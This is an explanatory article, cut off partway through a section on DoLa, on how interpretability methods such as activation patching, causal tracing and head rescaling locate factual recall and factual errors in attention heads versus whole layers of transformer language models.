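# Attention heads or whole layers: where factual recall and factual errors are located in transformer language models

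## How a model produces a fact, and how researchers look for the place

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and scores every possible next word or word fragment. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a competent model gives "Paris" the highest score. The prompt does not contain the answer, so the model must draw it from its weights, the numbers learned during training. Producing such a stored fact is called factual recall. A factual error is a false answer to a factual prompt. The model may lack the fact, or it may have stored the fact but output something else.

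Interpretability researchers study the computations inside language models, and they want to know which parts produce a correctly recalled fact or a wrong one. One practical motive is model editing, which tries to change a single fact by altering a few weights. Knowing the right place ought to help. A model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains small parallel units called attention heads. Some experiments trace a behaviour to a few heads and others trace it to whole layers. The results often conflict even when the behaviour is the same, partly because "where" has several meanings inside a transformer.

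### One prompt through the network

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, and in many models a second table adds a vector for the token's position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use because it is easy to analyze, each vector has 768 entries.

This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum kept separately at each token position, to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of describing a transformer. Its central observation is that, at any depth, the stream equals the original embedding plus all the outputs added so far. The models discussed here are decoder-only, meaning that information moves only forward through the text. The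 stream at "of" can therefore draw on the stream at "Tower", but not the reverse.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. For every position, a head computes a query vector from the stream there and compares it with a key vector from each position up to that point. These comparisons give attention weights, which are all positive and sum to one. The head also computes a value vector at each position and averages these vectors using the attention weights. Its output projection matrix then maps the result from the head's small working space (64 dimensions in GPT-2 small) back to the full width of the stream.

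Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives an idealised example with nearly this prompt. Before the head operates, earlier layers put something like "located in Paris" into the stream at "Tower". The key at "Tower" marks the last token of a proper noun, and the query at the end of the prompt matches it, so almost all the attention weight falls on "Tower". The value carries the location across, and the output projection turns it into a push towards "Paris". The head in this example only moves a result that earlier layers computed, which makes it unclear whether the head should count as the fact's location.

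The second part of a layer is the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. In GPT-2 small it expands the 768 entries to 3,072 neurons, applies a non-linear function and projects back down. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the whole layer in a form that, with slightly different symbols, looks like this:

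$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{\ell,h} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in that layer, $H$ is the number of heads, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP block, which takes as its input the stream with the heads' outputs already added. The output of a single head is

$$a_i^{\ell,h} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, x_j^{\ell-1}\, W_V^{\ell,h} W_O^{\ell,h}$$

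where $A_{ij}^{\ell,h}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. Both equations leave out bias terms and the normalisation that rescales the stream before each block.

Most software concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large output matrix, which makes the attention layer look like a single object. Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting this matrix into one block per head and adding up the separate products gives exactly the same vector. Researchers need this equality to cleanly separate one head's contribution from the others'.

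After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the account of factual recall that most earlier work shares. Early attention layers gather information from the subject's tokens into its last one ("Tower"). Early MLP blocks then add attributes of the subject to the stream at that position. Later, the final position extracts the attribute that the prompt calls for. If this is roughly right, producing one fact involves at least two positions and a good part of the network's depth, and heads and MLP blocks play different roles.

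### Swapping activations between two runs

A researcher could train a small classifier on the residual stream and find that "Paris" is decodable after, say, layer 8. That would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, gives this limitation as the reason for intervening instead.

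The usual intervention needs two prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study. The corrupted prompt is an altered version for which the behaviour changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" (answer "Paris") with "The Colosseum is in" (answer "Rome"), and they require the swapped words to have the same number of tokens so that positions line up. Activation patching then takes three runs:

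1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the outputs of its components.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the answer.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the saved clean one, and see how far the answer moves back towards "Paris".

Repeating the third run for every head, or every layer, gives a map of the model.

The components that activation patching finds depend on the pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a sentence about the Colosseum. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds the components that process the landmark, changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" finds those that select which attribute to recall, and using an Italian version of the sentence finds those that track the language. Patching doesn't detect a component that does the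 same thing on both prompts, such as one that raises the scores of all city names, however much the model depends on it.

Patching also works in the opposite direction. Restoring, the procedure above (called denoising in the literature), puts clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to bring the answer back. Removing (noising) puts corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary. The two methods can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Removing identifies the head, the neuron and the two word embeddings. Restoring identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already reflects what the head copied,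 while restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" corrupted.

A related technique, ablation, removes a component's contribution. Researchers set the component's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. The last of these is the same as a removing patch. Another variant corrupts the prompt instead, by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. Causal tracing, the method behind much of the layer-level work, grew out of this variant. The choice can affect the results, because some of these methods push the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

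Ablating heads one at a time takes one test per head, or 144 tests in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review early ablation studies in which researchers could remove most of a model's heads with little loss of performance. They warn against reading too much into this. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has a small effect and removing both has a large one. Later components can also change their output to offset an ablation, an effect called self-repair, which makes the ablated part look less important than it was. These complications affect any attempt to find a circuit, a small set of components and their connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour.

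### Putting a number on the effect

Most of the experiments in this field score the answer by its logit difference, the model's score for one answer token minus its score for a rival:

$$LD = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

For a factual error, the natural logit difference is between the true answer and the false one that the model gave. Subtracting cancels anything that raises both logits equally. Logit difference also suits the additive residual stream better than probability does. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started, so a map drawn in probabilities exaggerates changes that occur when the probability is near 50%. However, a patch can improve the logit difference merely by lowering the wrong answer's logit.

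Raw differences vary from prompt to prompt, so researchers convert them into recovery, the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that a patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the clean run gives a logit difference of +3 and the corrupted run gives −1. The gap is 4. If patching one head into the corrupted run brings the difference up to +1, the patch has closed 2 of those 4 units:

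$$\frac{1 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

A recovery of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Here a recovery of one half is enough to change the answer, because it moves the logit difference from −1, where the odds are about 2.7 to 1 for Rome, to +1, where they are about 2.7 to 1 for Paris. Values can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, some heads make the right answer less likely, and patching them gives a negative recovery.

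Direct logit attribution needs no second prompt. The final stream is a sum of component outputs and the unembedding is a linear map, so each component's output can go through the unembedding separately:

$$\text{attribution}(c) = c \cdot (u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}})$$

where $c$ is the output of a head or MLP block at the final position and $u$ is the unembedding vector of a token. Add up the attributions of all the components and the embedding, and the result is the model's logit difference, provided that the final normalisation uses the scale from the actual run. The method captures only this direct push and ignores a component's effects on later components. An early MLP block that loads "located in Paris" at "Tower" writes nothing at the final position, so the head that later carries the information there collects the credit.

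### Three things called a location

Papers use the word "layer" for several different objects. Nanda's glossary remarks on the confusion, since a transformer layer itself contains an attention layer and an MLP layer. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of which units researchers intervene on, notes that a "full layer" typically means the layer's output vector, which in a transformer is the whole stream at that depth and not only what the layer added to it. For the purposes of finding a fact, three objects matter:

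| What the experiment replaces | In the layer equation | What it contains | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at a given depth | $x_i^{\ell}$ | The embedding plus every output added at that position up to layer $\ell$ | Cumulative |
| One layer's own output | $\sum_h a_i^{\ell,h} + m_i^{\ell}$ | What layer $\ell$ adds; many studies patch only the attention part or only the MLP part | Incremental |
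| One head's output | $a_i^{\ell,h}$ | What a single head adds | Incremental |

High recovery from patching the residual stream at layer 20 means that the decisive information has arrived by layer 20, but it may have arrived at layer 5. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports an extreme case in a transformer for tables of data rather than text. Patching the full stream recovered about 100% of the effect at every layer. This result doesn't show where the computation happens, because replacing the entire state at any layer makes everything downstream run as it did on the clean input.

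Stream patches are most informative when researchers patch a single position and look for the layer where recovery rises. At the final token of a prompt like the Eiffel Tower one, the recovery curve must start at 0, because the two prompts share that token, and end at 1, because the final stream there fixes the answer. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports such a curve for a model that compares numbers. Across patches to the stream leaving layers 18 to 22, recovery at the last token rose most at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55. That rise of 0.46 points to something in layer 20. The next step was to patch that layer's heads one at a time and compare each result with that of patching its whole attention output. At layer 14 of the same model, patching a single clean head into a corrupted stream had almost no effect, and the test became usable only when the previous layer's stream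 was also restored.

Numbering conventions can make consistent results appear to disagree. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ran both kinds of sweep on GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In the stream sweep, the final position became active by layers 10 and 11. In the head sweep, the largest effect came from head 9 of layer 9 (usually written L9H9, counting from zero), with a recovery of 1.02. These results are consistent because the stream sweep patched the input to each layer, and layer 9's output first appears in the input to layer 10. Both fall in the late layers, roughly the last quarter of a network, or layers 9 to 11 in this model.

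"Incremental" describes only what a patch inserts. A head's clean output still depends on everything computed before it in the clean run. If a late head carries "Paris" to the end of the prompt, patching it also inserts the results of all the MLP blocks that produced "Paris". Head-level patching can therefore give a high score to a component that only passes along an answer computed earlier.

### When the two levels disagree

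Some disagreements between methods remain after all this is taken into account. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) has a clear example in Pythia-1B, a small open model, though the behaviour is not factual recall. After a few labelled examples in the prompt, the model repeats the labels it has seen even where they make no sense for the new item. Patching combinations of layers pointed to layer 7, which appeared in all ten of the best combinations, but direct logit attribution and head-by-head patching both ranked a head in layer 10 first.

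A researcher who ran only the layer experiment would report layer 7, one who ran only the head experiment would report L10H5, and neither would be mistaken. Heads in layer 7 had on average 5.2 times the recovery of heads in other layers, so the layer does well as a block even though the head with the largest effect is in layer 10. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the heads' effects don't simply add. The best head restored 16.7% of the gap by itself, so the top four could restore at most 67% if their effects added. Together, those four heads, spread over layers 7, 8 and 10, restored 87.6%.

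The same kind of conflict has left researchers with three views of factual recall. Some attribute it to particular attention heads, some treat whole layers as the right unit, and others think it is spread across so many components that no short list of heads or layers can account for it. More detailed measurements would settle the dispute if the effects of a layer's heads and its MLP block added up to the effect of the whole layer. If they do not, head-level and layer-level experiments measure different quantities, and improving one kind will not make it a substitute for the other.

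## The view that particular attention heads carry factual recall

In the prompt "The capital of France is", the model predicts the answer at the last position, one token after "France". Only attention heads move information between positions, so the architecture requires at least one head to bring information about France to the last position. The head view adds the empirical claim that, for a given kind of fact, a few heads move most of this information, and changing those heads changes the answer.

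People who hold this view generally accept that MLP blocks prepare or finish the answer, but they argue that recall is easiest to see and control in the heads. A researcher can see which word a head attends to, read what its weights do to that word, and rescale the head without changing the rest of the network. The main evidence comes from three papers published in 2023 and 2024, mostly on models that were small for the time. One studies plain recall, and the other two study what a model outputs when the prompt contains a false statement that conflicts with a fact the model has stored.

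### Capitals in GPT-2 small

The study of plain recall is Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They combined 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", with 15 countries to make 225 prompts for GPT-2 small. To rank the model's 144 heads they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along its direct route to the final residual stream, while later components still receive the original. For each head they replaced the output at the last position with an average over the 225 prompts, which removes most of what was specific to the country. They then measured the percentage change in the right capital's score:

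$$\Delta = \left(\frac{s_{\text{patched}}}{s_{\text{original}}} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

Here $s$ is the capital's logit minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary.

Two heads stood out, L9H8 and L10H0, and both attend mainly to the country name. Lv and colleagues compared how much attention each head placed on the country with how far its output pointed towards the country's token, measured as the dot product with that token's unembedding vector. The correlation was 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0, and they concluded that these heads copy the country's name to the final position.

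These correlations concern "France" rather than "Paris". They are also less surprising than they look. A head's output is a sum weighted by attention, so if a head copies whatever it attends to, more attention on "France" will produce more "France" in its output. The correlations show what the two heads write, but the evidence that this affects the answer comes from the path patching.

The weights of L9H8 gave a more striking result. One can feed a country to the head's value and output matrices and see which tokens come out:

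$$x_{\text{France}}\, W_V^{9,8}\, W_O^{9,8} \;\rightarrow\; \text{unembedding} \;\rightarrow\; \text{top-scoring tokens}$$

Correct capitals appeared among the five top-scoring tokens when the input was the residual stream from the country's position. But MLP blocks before layer 9 could already have added "Paris" to that stream, so Lv and colleagues repeated the test with the country's raw embedding, which no layer had processed. Some capitals still appeared. L10H0 is a useful control because it also copies country names, but its matrices don't turn them into capitals. At least part of the mapping from countries to capitals seems to be in the weights of the layer 9 head.

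Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) reported earlier evidence of the same kind in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They found seven heads in GPT-2 that each extracted the right attribute for at least 10% of their queries. The weights of these "knowledge hubs" encoded hundreds of associations across various relations.

L9H8 does not respond to every kind of fact, however. When Lv and colleagues switched to prompts about which company developed a product, L10H0 remained active but L9H8 did not. Rewording the capital prompts as "X's capital is" left both heads important but made others, such as L11H2 and L7H8, more influential. The same search in larger models found other heads that move the country name, including L19H15 in OPT-1.3B and L19H8 and L21H15 in Llama-2-7B. *InversionView* (2024), which introduces a method for reading the information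 in a model's activations, also found some specialisation among heads. Most of the 25 heads it examined for factual recall moved the subject's main attribute, but L31H0 tended to extract language or nationality.

The capital study also gives MLP blocks a large role, so it could support the view that favours layers too. At the end of layer 9, GPT-2 small still assigns the country a higher probability than its capital. The capital overtakes the country only after the MLP block in layer 10. Lv and colleagues approximated that block's output as a weighted sum of the heads' outputs and the incoming stream, plus a constant vector. Within the plane defined by the two tokens' unembedding vectors, the constant pointed almost exactly from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, compared with 0.361 for the block's whole output. In their account, heads supply the argument, "France",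 and an MLP block applies most of the function that turns it into "Paris".

Path patching also does not explain how L9H8 comes to attend to the country. When Lv and colleagues traced the inputs to its queries and keys, they found scattered heads, each with a very small effect, and they suspect that several routes can substitute for one another. The short list of heads therefore covers only the last step before the output.

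GPT-2 small also does not reliably give the capital. It assigned the capital an average final probability of 5.53% on these prompts, partly because it tends to continue with safe words such as "not". The experiment locates what raises the capital's score, a weaker result than locating what makes the model answer correctly.

### A stored capital against a stated one

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) had already tried to control recall through a single head. They told the model, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, then asked it for the capital of Poland. They counted "Warsaw" as the memorised answer and "London" as the in-context answer. They created 62,992 such prompts by pairing countries with other countries' capitals.

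Most of the head experiments used Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 384 heads. Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts that the model answered from memory and 100 that it answered from context, and used direct logit attribution to score how much each head favoured the memorised city, "Warsaw", over the city stated in the prompt, "London". They called heads that consistently favoured the memorised city memory heads, and those that consistently favoured the stated city in-context heads. They then multiplied a candidate head's value vectors by a factor $\alpha$, which scales the head's whole output. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the output, and a negative factor reverses it. The strongest memory head was L15H7 and the strongest in-context head was L19H14.

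Setting $\alpha = -0.7$ on L15H7 changed 86% of the sampled memorised answers to in-context ones. On the full set of prompts, in-context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%) and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. The intervention also removed the model's usual tendency to rely on memory more often for countries that are common in its training data. These are very large effects for a change to one head in 384. The same procedure selected L17H17 as the memory head in Pythia-2.8b and L35H19 in GPT2-xl.

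Increasing the share of memorised answers was much harder, and amplifying the memory head raised it only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough when MLP layers store the facts. That would explain the asymmetry, because adjusting a head to suppress a fact can keep it out of the output, but amplifying the head cannot add a fact that never reached it.

The 86% figure comes from setting $\alpha = -0.7$, which reverses the sign of the head's contribution and scales it to 70% of its normal size. This change is 1.7 times as large as removing the head, so a head can have a strong effect under this treatment and still contribute modestly in normal operation.

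The intervention also changed how the model phrased its answers. The number that began by restating "The capital of" the country "is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 gave the in-context city. Reversing L15H7 may therefore work largely by making the model repeat the prompt's sentence, including the false city. Yu and colleagues raise a similar possibility but do not test it. The totals are also consistent with this explanation. In-context answers rose by about 60 percentage points while memorised answers fell by only 39, so roughly 21 points came from prompts on which the model had previously given neither city, usually because it just repeated the country's name.

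More recent results make this explanation more plausible. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the behavioural part of the work on 31 models, without rescaling any heads. The broad trends mostly held, but wording alone could change the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital in the original question format, but gave it 95% of the time when the question was replaced by the opening "Of course, the capital of". If a few words can do this, a head that changes how the answer begins could also flip many answers without carrying the fact itself.

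To see what L15H7 does, Yu and colleagues broke its combined value and output matrix into its main directions and decoded each one into words. Many were geographical, including clusters around Italy, Greece and Brazil, whereas an in-context head showed no geographical theme. The decoding shows the head's subject matter but not whether the head raises or lowers the scores of those words, since it can write along a direction with either sign.

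On CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, scaling the same head by the same amount reduced both memorised and in-context answers and produced more invalid ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the head handles geographical knowledge and not truth in general. Another sample of prompts led them to a second candidate for capitals, L11H11, which had a similar effect when rescaled but no readable geographical content.

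### Late heads that hold back a false answer

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of facts in *Competition of Mechanisms*. They took 10,000 CounterFact items that GPT-2 small completed correctly on its own and put a false version in front of each, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The false token then scored higher than the true one in 96% of cases.

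Ortu and colleagues used direct logit attribution to measure how much each block, and then each head, contributed to the difference between the true and false tokens' logits. Layers 0 to 4 contributed almost nothing, and attention blocks contributed more than MLP blocks. They report that a few heads made most of the attention contribution. Two heads supplied 75% of layer 7's contribution to the false token, and L9H6 and L9H9 supplied 65% of layer 9's. L10H7 and L11H10 supplied about 70% of the whole network's contribution to the true token.

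Those last two heads attend to "Google" and lower its score, so "Apple" gains only by comparison. One would expect them instead to use the subject, "iPhone", to retrieve "Apple". Ortu and colleagues were surprised that most of the support for the fact came from suppressing the false word, though earlier research had already found the same two heads suppressing copied words in GPT-2 small.

Lv and colleagues also found L10H7 and L11H10 in plain capital prompts, but classed them as negative heads that work against the right answer. Blocking them in those prompts mainly reduced the suppression of the country's name. The two findings are consistent if these heads suppress words that have already appeared in the prompt. The heads would then look factual when the prompt contains a false premise, because the repeated word is the wrong answer, and would seem to work against the right answer in a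 plain prompt, where the repeated word is the subject. L10H0 also has different effects in different prompts, supporting the capital in plain recall and the false token after "Redefine". Labels such as "memory head" or "factual head" thus describe a head's effect on one kind of prompt, and that effect may have little to do with stored facts.

When Ortu and colleagues ablated the two suppressing heads together, the share of prompts on which the true answer won fell from 4.13% to 0.65%, which eliminated most of the few cases where the fact had survived. Amplification had a much larger effect. Multiplying the attention weight from the last token to the false word by 5, in those two heads only, raised the share to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised it from 30% to 50%. The edits changed two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values and three of Pythia's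 270,848.

This is strong evidence that a few heads can control the outcome of such a conflict, but it is less evidence of where the model stores "Apple". The intervention strengthens an existing suppression without having to retrieve the fact, and the 50% counts cases in which the true token scored higher than the false one. The multiplied attention weights also no longer sum to one, so the heads operate in a way they never do on their own. Ortu and colleagues strengthened factual answers where Yu and colleagues had largely failed, and they suggest that a broader set of topics, a different prompt, or a narrower edit may explain the difference. Suppression may also contribute, because suppressing a word in the prompt doesn't depend on how well the model knows the fact.

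Both conflict studies rank heads by a difference between two answers, which makes it hard to distinguish a head that retrieves the true answer from one that blocks the false answer. Plain recall prompts avoid this problem because they contain no rival answer. The paper on capitals is therefore the most direct evidence of the three about where recall happens, and it attributes the decisive step to an MLP block.

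### What became of the head view

Later research has supported the idea that intervening on heads is an effective way to change a model's answers, but has weakened the idea that each head has a fixed function. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the original study's main results on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found much less specialisation among heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

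Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, removed heads from Gemma-2b under two kinds of conflict. They identified the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the stated answer after a one-sentence false claim. When a whole paragraph supported the claim, removing two of the four lowered that probability instead. Removals that helped individually could also partly offset each other when combined. In one test, the probability of the memorised answer rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with the best head removed and to 0.24 with the best three removed, but fell back to 0.14 with the best ten removed.

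The JuICE method keeps only heads that never work against the desired answer under any of the conflict types tested. It runs the model once to save those heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies of them in a second run. With about five heads, selected from four examples, it beat the alternatives in most comparisons across six models. Intervening on individual heads has worked well for steering models, but the selection step is needed because many influential heads do not keep the same role.

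Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, removed the false statement from the prompt and instead trained four models on contradictory facts, such as two universities for the same invented person, so that both answers came from the weights. Interventions on selected heads did better than layer-wise ones in all four models. In GPT-2 XL, patching the best single attention layer flipped 23.5% of the answers about invented people. Selected heads have an advantage here because patching a whole layer also replaces heads that do unrelated work or have the opposite effect. All the interventions were much less effective for real people and events, where heads devoted to one of the competing facts were far rarer. Pham and colleagues found no heads that resolve such conflicts in general.

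## The view that layers are the right unit

In GPT-2 small, the capital ranked above the country only after the MLP block in layer 10. A search restricted to attention heads would have missed that step, because an MLP block has no heads. Researchers who prefer to work with layers usually cite two findings, which they often conflate. The first is that MLP blocks in the early and middle layers retrieve the fact at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"). The second is that late layers determine the model's answer at the final token of the prompt.

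Evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other, because late layers may only deliver a fact that earlier layers retrieved.

### Tracing the fact to the subject

The first claim goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). They took 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (answer "Seattle"). Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with noise in place of a second prompt:

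1. Run the model on the prompt and save the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. Run it again after adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put the saved stream back at one token and one layer, and let everything downstream run as usual.

The indirect effect of that one state is the probability it gives back to the right answer:

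$$IE = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Averaging over all the statements gives the average indirect effect. For scale, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by about 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0% in the clean runs to 8.5% in the noisy ones.

Restoring the residual stream had large effects at the final token in the last layers, as any patch of the full stream would, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. At that subject token, restoring the stream at layer 15 alone brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

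Because the stream is cumulative, this result does not identify what wrote the decisive part. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention blocks separately. Restoring a single block's output had almost no effect. They therefore restored ten consecutive layers at a time, from four below a chosen layer to five above it, and obtained these peaks:

| What the experiment restores | Token | Layers at the peak | Average gain (percentage points) |
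|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | Last of subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last of subject | 13–22 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of subject | not given | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of prompt | 28–37 | 8.0 |

The second and third rows are the usual evidence that MLP blocks retrieve facts. The last row gets less notice, although ten attention blocks at the end of the prompt restored slightly more than the ten best MLP blocks did at the subject. The experiment shows that MLP blocks matter more than attention at the subject's last token, but not that they do overall.

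A further test strengthens the case for MLP blocks. Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs for the subject's last token at their noisy values, then restored the clean stream at one layer as before. Restoring it at a low layer no longer helped, but restoring it at a higher layer worked about as well as it had without the freeze. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this difference between low and higher layers. A clean early state therefore seems to help only because the MLP blocks above it process it, and that processing seems to be complete by the higher layers.

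From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP blocks work as a memory. In their account, each block receives an input that identifies the subject and outputs stored properties of it. These outputs accumulate over several layers, and attention later copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that the exact layer within the middle range does not matter, and that any one of these blocks could store any fact. So the paper most often cited for placing facts in layers treats neighbouring layers as interchangeable. Meng and colleagues went on to edit facts in the MLP weights of a single layer, but writing a fact into a layer does not show that the layer held it before.

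Results also vary between facts, which the averages don't show. When Meng and colleagues chose the best layer for each statement separately, restoring the stream at the subject's last token raised the answer's probability to 19.5% on average, more than any single layer achieved across all statements. In some prompts the decisive token came earlier in the subject, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric".

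Other models show the same general pattern. Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first few layers had a larger role there. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including some that fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLP blocks, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. Restoring single layers again had little effect, so this study also restored windows of layers.

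"Middle layers" is a loose description. Hochman and colleagues looked for the layer by which a model has processed the subject enough to answer. They copied the stream at the subject's tokens from one layer into all the later layers, to stop further processing there, and recorded the earliest layer at which this left the answer unchanged. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, though for some facts it was as late as layer 20. These averages are proportionally much earlier than the layers 13 to 22 of 48 found by causal tracing, but the models and the tests both differ. In causal tracing, the restored outputs have to outweigh noise already in the stream, which may favour later layers, whereas Hochman and colleagues left the prompt intact.

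### How the fact reaches the end of the prompt

Causal tracing finds states that are sufficient to restore an answer, but it does not show when information leaves the subject. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023), which also described the "knowledge hubs", examined this question using about 1,200 correctly answered prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

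Geva and colleagues' main intervention, attention knockout, stops one position from attending to another. A head turns its comparison scores into attention weights with a softmax, so setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero. They blocked attention from the final token to a chosen group of earlier tokens in every head at once, then measured how much the answer's probability fell. They did this across nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information that cannot cross in one layer may cross in a neighbouring one.

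Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation ("is in the city of"), cut it by 35 to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers. Information about the relation arrived before information about the subject, even when the subject came first in the prompt. Geva and colleagues used these results and other measurements to develop the three-step account of recall that most later work shares.

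**Subject enrichment.** Geva and colleagues measured how many of a subject's attributes the residual stream holds at the subject's last token. They applied the unembedding to the stream, took the 50 top-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, excluding common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share approached 50% in the upper layers. Zeroing the MLP outputs of ten consecutive early layers reduced it by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30%.

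**Relation transfer.** Attention carries the relation to the final token, which can then select among the attributes.

Geva and colleagues counted an attribute extraction whenever a single block's output at the final token, passed through the unembedding by itself, had the model's eventual answer as its top token. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block did this on 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks.

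Extraction involved more than copying, because at that moment the answer ranked on average only about 1,000th among the tokens promoted by the subject's stream, and the attention block's output moved it to first place. On this account, MLP blocks load the attributes and attention selects one, so the paper by Geva and colleagues supports the head view on this step.

Its results also give a reason to prefer layers even for attention. In about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, some head's weights mapped one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. These mappings were spread over 150 heads, an eighth of the model's total, mostly between layers 24 and 45. Different facts used different heads within this band of layers, so the band describes where the mappings occur more consistently than any particular head does.

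The enrichment figures are less direct evidence than the knockout results. The measure counts words related to the subject, whether or not they include the answer. It also applies the final unembedding to intermediate streams, an approximation that Geva and colleagues acknowledge is worst in early layers. They argue that approximation error cannot explain the whole trend, because the share of related words was low in the raw embeddings and still rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

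### Late layers and the choice of answer

The second claim has had most influence through *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a method for making models more truthful. The paper illustrated the idea with a model that has to name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle", a plausible wrong answer, had a similar probability at every depth, while "Olympia", the right one, became more probable in the higher layers. If late layers add factual knowledge in this way, favouring tokens whose probability rises late could make the model more likely to answer correctly.

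The method needs no training or extra data about the question. At each step it puts the final token's stream through the unembedding at a set of earlier layers as well as the last one. It then selects the earlier layer $M$ whose predictions differ most from those of the final layer $N$, using a standard distance between probability distributions (the Jensen–Shannon divergence). Each candidate token $x$ gets the score

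$$F(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

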